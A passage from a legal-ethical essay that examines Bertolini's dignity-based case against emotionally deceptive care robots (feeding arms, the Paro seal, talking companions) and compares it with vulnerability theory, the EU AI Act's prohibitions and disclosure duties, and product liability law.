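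The law already addresses such pressure. Berzuk and colleagues mention that undue influence can invalidate late changes to a will, and that bars owe their customers a duty of care because they profit from selling drinks that lower inhibitions. They want similar duties for companies that design robots to lower people's guard.

These experiments show people giving in to a robot in front of them, which is very different from deciding over several weeks whether to buy one. They seem more relevant to the widow a year later, when she is attached to the robot and the manufacturer raises the subscription price. But they are only evidence that her consent may be defective, and the natural remedy for that is to remove the pressure and ask her again, preferably with the robot in another room. If she still wants it, Berzuk and colleagues give us little reason to refuse her. Bertolini would refuse her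 anyway, and to justify that he has to appeal to human dignity.

### What dignity requires

Zardiashvili and Fosch-Villaronga want dignity to be the overarching principle for governing healthcare robots, but they acknowledge that it is vague, quoting a summary of the academic debate in which dignity is "powerful, yet useless and vague". They respond by using a "minimum core" that the legal scholar Christopher McCrudden identified in human rights law: every human being has intrinsic worth; others must respect that worth, which rules out some forms of treatment; and the state exists for individuals, not the other way round. This core is enough to condemn torture, but it doesn't settle the argument about Paro, because people on both sides can accept all of it.

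The French courts have not made the concept of dignity much clearer. The judges in Marseille saw no affront to dignity in a show that the Conseil d'État found degrading by its very purpose. Frydman admitted that the limits of the concept shift, and noted that in 1924 the Conseil d'État had let a mayor ban a boxing match as contrary to "moral hygiene". He expected judges to interpret dignity narrowly. Yet in January 2014 the Conseil d'État relied partly on dignity to stop a show by the comedian Dieudonné. The textbook *L'essentiel du droit administratif général* calls that order controversial. In *Dieudonné et Zemmour, même combat !*, Dupré de Boulois argues that the case law has been drifting, and satirises it with an invented ruling that bans a politician's public meeting because of what speakers might say there.

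Germany's Federal Constitutional Court was also wary of the phrase "in a manner which violates human dignity" in a criminal provision. In its *Order of the First Senate of 20 October 1992*, it accepted the phrase only if courts follow its interpretation.

Bertolini could fairly answer that equality and freedom are vague too, yet courts still apply them. I find that convincing for dignity as a general aim of policy, but less so for a prohibition that consent cannot lift, because people need to know in advance what it forbids.

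Dignity can also be a reason to respect the user's choice. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities lists respect for dignity together with autonomy, including the freedom to make one's own choices. Zardiashvili and Fosch-Villaronga use the Convention to look for robots that might promote dignity, and their candidates include feeding robots, exoskeletons, therapeutic robots and even sex robots for disabled people. They also warn that robots can objectify patients and dehumanise care, so they don't treat dignity as only a matter of choice. Bertolini's best reply is that if dignity meant only respect for choice, it would add nothing to self-determination and could not explain why nobody may sell themselves into slavery. But slavery takes away every later choice, while the widow can still put her robot away.

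Bertolini's co-author Carli later based her 2024 thesis instead on vulnerability theory, which holds that everyone is vulnerable because all people depend on one another and on institutions, although circumstances affect how vulnerable they are. Carli objects that EU rules on manipulation assume that some people are immune to it, and so fail the real average user, who isn't perfectly rational. On this view, the widow and the man with dementia differ only in how vulnerable they are.

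Bertolini and Arian start from much the same premise, since they regard frailty as part of human nature and not as a defect, but Carli reaches a less absolute conclusion. Carli argues that vulnerability becomes a weakness when resilience doesn't balance it, so an assessment should examine what makes a user dependent on a particular robot, and whether its design and the law protect her enough. Carli also counts the benefits of deception, which Bertolini's rule leaves out. For the widow, this would mean asking who else she talks to, and what would happen to her if the manufacturer went bankrupt and the robot stopped working. The answers might justify restrictions, and they could change as her health does.

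## Which robots would his framework allow, and what would it change in design and law?

Bertolini never published a checklist, but Bertolini and Arian end *Do robots care?* with enough criteria to build one. Put in order, they come to four questions:

1. Is the robot's main purpose to engage its user emotionally? If so, the use is deceptive and inadmissible, whatever the user wants.
2. If not, does the robot replace human contact? Then it "might" violate dignity.
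3. Does someone replace carers mainly to save money? Then it does violate dignity.
4. Does the robot make its user more independent? If it has passed the earlier questions, it is welcome.

The order is a reconstruction, and two of the four verdicts below are inferences from his general rules.

| Use | Emotional purpose? | Replaces contact? | Cost-cutting? | More independence? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
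| Feeding arm that frees a carer to talk | No | No | No | Yes | Allowed (stated) |
| Same arm, used to remove the carer | No | Yes | Yes | In part | Inadmissible (stated) |
| Robot seal in supervised dementia therapy | Yes, on a strict reading | No | No | No | Probably inadmissible (inferred) |
| Talking companion for people living alone | Yes | Depends on the user's life | Not for the user | No | Inadmissible (inferred) |

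The verdicts on the feeding arm are the firmest, because Bertolini discusses that case himself. He expects the arm to give residents more company, since several people who no longer need spoon-feeding can eat together and talk with a single carer. But this also costs less than having a carer feed each resident separately, so a manager could describe the same rota as a social lunch or as a saving. Bertolini's conclusion depends on the "primary aim", which an inspector would struggle to establish. The inspector could more easily check how much conversation each resident had before and after the arm was introduced.

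Some residents may also dislike the arm. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), which combines a literature review with focus groups, warns that old people may feel humiliated when a robot rather than a human carer helps them with personal tasks, and that such reactions vary across cultures. Bertolini wants dignity to be assessed objectively, so a resident's feelings would not decide whether the arm is allowed in general, but she should still be free to refuse it. In his scheme, a person's choice becomes valid once a use has passed the dignity test, and that presumably includes the choice to refuse.

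The talking companion is similar to Jibo. Bertolini does not judge Jibo separately, but his rule against robots that simulate friendship would almost certainly exclude it.

### The seal and the 2022 chapter

Paro, the robotic seal, is the hard case. Bertolini and Arian report that it calms agitated patients and improves their mood, yet they conclude that emotionally deceptive uses should be "overall dismissed". They don't say whether this includes a seal that a therapist brings in for a quarter of an hour and then takes away. A strict reading would include it, because they class Paro as a companion robot, it simulates emotion, and in their view good results cannot make up for a violation of dignity.

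Their own distinction between care and cure supports the opposite conclusion. They hesitate to call feeding arms and monitoring robots a cure because those devices don't lessen disturbing symptoms, but they say Paro does. A therapist could therefore argue that the seal's main purpose is treatment and that its displays of affection are only the means. Paro would then pass the first question, though Bertolini would probably answer that a treatment that works by deceiving the patient is still deceptive.

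The abstract of *Automated Care-Taking* (2022) makes the seal easier to justify. In it, Bertolini and Arian describe a right to care that covers a patient's overall well-being, including socialisation, personal independence and dignity. They argue that only a deontological approach, which judges acts by duties and rights rather than by results, fits European constitutions. They say dignity protects people from emotional manipulation, isolation and being used as instruments.

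They then condemn technologies that create the delusion that a machine cares "and whose primary purpose is to replace human relations and contact". If that "and" means that a robot must do both, the prohibition doesn't cover the therapist's seal, which deceives without replacing anyone. Nor does it cover the talking companion if its user has no one to replace and its makers didn't aim at replacement, although the second condition would be hard to meet for a product sold as a best friend. The sentence may equally be a loose description of one kind of robot with two bad features. The abstract isn't detailed enough to show that Bertolini changed his mind between 2020 and 2022, but it does state a narrower prohibition.

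The same abstract is more favorable to assistive robots than the earlier chapter. Bertolini and Arian want lawmakers to accept devices that strengthen "physical and psychological independence" and "eventually" to support them with specific policies. ("Eventually" may be a slip for the Italian *eventualmente*, "where appropriate".) The feeding arm clearly qualifies. A defender of Paro could argue that it strengthens psychological independence, since a calmer patient may manage more alone, but would need evidence about independence and not just mood.

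### Can an absolute limit also balance?

Bertolini and Carli wrote about manipulation in the same year, when the AI Act was still a proposal. They argued that a robot's pleasant design and simulated feelings can affect the user's will and undermine their physical and psychological integrity. They criticised the proposal's list of prohibited practices and suggested human dignity as a "balancing principle".

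Their abstract refers to "controversial aspects" of the bans without listing them, but the draft had one obvious weakness. According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, the general ban on manipulation originally covered only "subliminal techniques", and only where the system was intended to modify behaviour. A robot that tilts its head and says it missed you is manipulating you openly, so the ban would hardly have applied to it. The final Act extended the ban to manipulative and deceptive techniques and to unintended effects.

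The word "balancing" is hard to reconcile with the 2020 chapter, in which dignity "might not be compromised". If balancing means weighing a patient's dignity against innovation or a care home's budget, the two texts contradict each other. They are compatible if dignity is the standard by which lawmakers weigh everything else, such as a robot's usefulness against the user's privacy. A judge can also examine the circumstances to decide whether a use violates dignity and, if it does, refuse to weigh anything against that violation.

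Carli's other papers suggest something like this second meaning. In her 2021 article on deception, she calls dignity an "objective and external criterion", as Bertolini does, but also asks how it can balance the benefits of deception against the harm. She says she doesn't mean to condemn machines with social features outright. Carli, Najjar and Calvaresi (2022), in *Human-Social Robots Interaction*, would use dignity to decide case by case how humanlike a robot may be, according to the class of device, the type of user and the task. They treat the user's psychological integrity as the overriding aim and leave the procedure to future research. Carli and Najjar (2023), in *Reconsidering Deception in Social Robotics*, add that people get attached to objects anyway, so trying to eliminate deception may be pointless.

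These are Carli's views, from papers Bertolini didn't co-write. But if he accepts a case-by-case method, he can't reject every emotionally engaging robot in advance. The supervised seal would then have a fair chance of being allowed, while the decision on the talking companion would depend on its design and its buyer.

*The subtle line between personalization and user manipulation* (Bertolini, 2024) is a small sign that he moved in this direction, and one exception to his later focus on liability and farm robots. Its abstract calls personalisation key to making people comfortable with robots in daily life, and notes that different cultures may read the same gesture differently. Its subtitle proposes a method for assessing AI systems, and assessing companion robots for manipulation makes little sense unless some of them can pass.

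### Design, privacy and money

Bertolini wants dignity to guide research and product design early on. The feeding arm, for example, might be designed for use at a shared table and be quiet enough for conversation. A talking robot would be designed without displays of feeling that its task doesn't need. Carli and colleagues give the example of Pepper, which scratches its head or appears to think aloud before answering. This behavior fills the processing time, but people associate it with reflection and trust the answer more. A light that signals "processing" would also fill the pause.

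In 2018, Bertolini and Aiello had already listed privacy, liability and financing alongside isolation, and wanted remedies to start in the design phase. Privacy is a particular problem with robots that people like. Carli reports that children and old people tell a friendly robot things they would otherwise keep to themselves, without knowing what it does with the information. She also describes a project in which a robot encouraged people with serious cognitive difficulties to respond to it emotionally, so that it could record their likes, dislikes and moods and track their disease. The robot made mistakes that the patients could not reliably correct, because dementia had made them unsure of their own inner states. Such patients' consent to data collection is weak at the start, and they have little chance of noticing later that the record is wrong.

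This affects the verdict on the seal. A seal that responds to touch and stores nothing raises few privacy concerns, but one that sends a patient's reactions to its manufacturer raises more, even if it looks and moves the same. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, has included AI companions in its six technology trends for 2025–2026. In its podcast notice *Meet your AI companion*, Cakurdova and Bernardo ask whether "data extraction through intimacy" affects people's behaviour and self-determination.

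The 2022 chapter's call to support assistive technologies suggests a fairly simple funding policy. A health service could subsidise feeding arms on condition that the care home keeps its staff, and spend nothing on companions. That would be much milder than prohibition, and Bertolini's case for it doesn't depend on whether a robotic seal violates dignity. Liability is less straightforward. In 2013 he saw grounds for easing the liability of makers of robotic hands, because the devices help disabled people and sell in small numbers. The same reasons apply to a feeding arm, but not to a talking companion aimed at a mass market.

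### What the law now prohibits

The AI Act's first two bans have applied since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort behaviour, and Article 5(1)(b) covers exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or a social or economic situation. Both bind the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them. The first ban applies only if the practice "causes or is reasonably likely to cause the persons significant harm", according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The second also requires significant harm.

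The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how it interprets these bans. They are not binding, and the Commission leaves the authoritative interpretation to the EU Court of Justice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's summary, the bans cover psychological harm, and its significance depends on factors such as severity, duration, cumulative effects and the vulnerability of the person affected. One example of a banned system is a therapeutic chatbot that exploits people with cognitive disabilities to make them buy expensive medical products. The bans do not cover a system that appeals to emotions but is transparent and accurate.

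Both bans partly match Bertolini's view. The guidelines connect them with human dignity and say that people must not become "mere tools for achieving certain ends". *Chapter II*, a guide to the prohibitions, says that consent cannot make a prohibited practice lawful and that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. EU law therefore already contains a limit of the kind he defends, but its threshold is significant harm, while he thinks deception alone justifies a limit.

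Neither feeding-arm case is near that limit. An arm that moves when someone presses a button may not be an AI system under the Act. The supervised seal is probably permitted too, since stroking it leads to no harmful decision. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also protects lawful medical treatment, for instance when the patient or a legal representative has explicitly consented. The recital thus lets consent help justify a practice, which Bertolini says consent cannot do.

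Article 5 of the AI Act would prohibit the talking companion only if it did something worse than simulate affection. Suppose it pleads with an 80-year-old not to cancel an expensive subscription, and she runs through her savings. Article 5(1)(b) might then apply, if the company was exploiting a vulnerability due to her age. A lonely man of 35 would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a), because loneliness is not among the vulnerabilities listed in Article 5(1)(b). Galli and Novelli (2024) criticise this approach in *The Many Meanings of Vulnerability in the AI Act*. They argue that every interaction between people and AI involves some vulnerability, and that its degree depends on the design.

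Article 50 applies more widely but requires less. Since 2 August 2026, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must make sure that users know they are dealing with AI. The Digital Omnibus, this year's set of amendments to the Act, postponed the rules on high-risk systems but not this duty. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* explains that the only extension under Article 50 was for marking AI-generated content, and ran until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market.

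The talking companion must therefore identify itself as AI, unless that is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The same duty may apply to the seal if its software counts as AI, and a nurse may find it obvious that the seal is a machine when her patient does not. But telling a man with advanced dementia that Paro is a machine won't help if he can't remember it, and people who buy a talking companion usually know already. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that the disclosure duty applies in addition to the ban on deceptive techniques, which is much narrower. A company that discloses everything can let the robot say "I love you" every evening without breaking either rule.

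### Who pays for the harm?

The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats robots as products, as Bertolini had earlier, and expressly covers software. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person generally has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Compensable damage includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health", so grief at a robot's breakdown is not enough without a recognised medical condition.

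All four robots can fall under the directive, though for different kinds of harm. The feeding arm might injure someone's mouth, whether or not a carer is present. Paro might give a patient an electric shock. A talking companion might worsen a user's depression after a software update, and the manufacturer can be liable for defects that arise from updates under its control. The directive doesn't compensate anyone for an affront to dignity, and it doesn't give feeding arms the special treatment that Bertolini's 2013 argument would support.

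Limongelli (2025), in *The Architecture of Influence*, a doctoral thesis that Bertolini supervised, argues that developers and manufacturers remain responsible for manipulation by AI systems when they could have foreseen it. Limongelli also questions "benevolent deception" in elder care, but bases the argument on self-determination, which Limongelli takes to require adequate information and protection from exploitation as well as freedom from coercion. Unlike Bertolini's approach, this one protects the user's choice instead of overriding it, and it is closer to current law.

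The biggest gap between his framework and these rules is in the clearest case, where a care home buys a feeding arm and dismisses the carer. The arm works and neither deceives nor injures anyone, so the AI Act's bans and product liability offer no remedy. Closing the gap would depend more on rules for care homes, such as minimum staffing or a duty to provide company at meals, than on rules about robots.

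### When no carer is available

A ban on companion robots would fall hardest on people with nobody else. Health Progress reports that a growing share of people are ageing alone and that many struggle to afford assisted living or long-term care. The fall in workers per pensioner that Bertolini and Arian cite suggests that the shortage is not just a matter of mean budgets. There is also some evidence of benefit. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* cites a 2024 paper by De Freitas and others whose title states its finding, "AI Companions Reduce Loneliness". (De Freitas also led the research on apps that pressure users to stay.)

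Bertolini's argument about isolation is weakest when no human visitor would have come anyway, because the robot then replaces no one. That leaves only his objection that the robot deceives its user, which is doubtful if the user understands what the robot is. He could reply that the shortage of carers is partly a choice, and that a council has less reason to recruit them if every flat has a robot.

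The right to care in the 2022 chapter gives Bertolini a better answer than a ban. If a lonely woman has a right to human concern, the authority that owes it to her has not met its duty by sending a robot. Carli mentions a similar right, to meaningful human contact, proposed in a Rathenau Institute report for the Council of Europe. Under either right, she could keep the robot while she waits for a visitor, and the authority would have to record her as still waiting.
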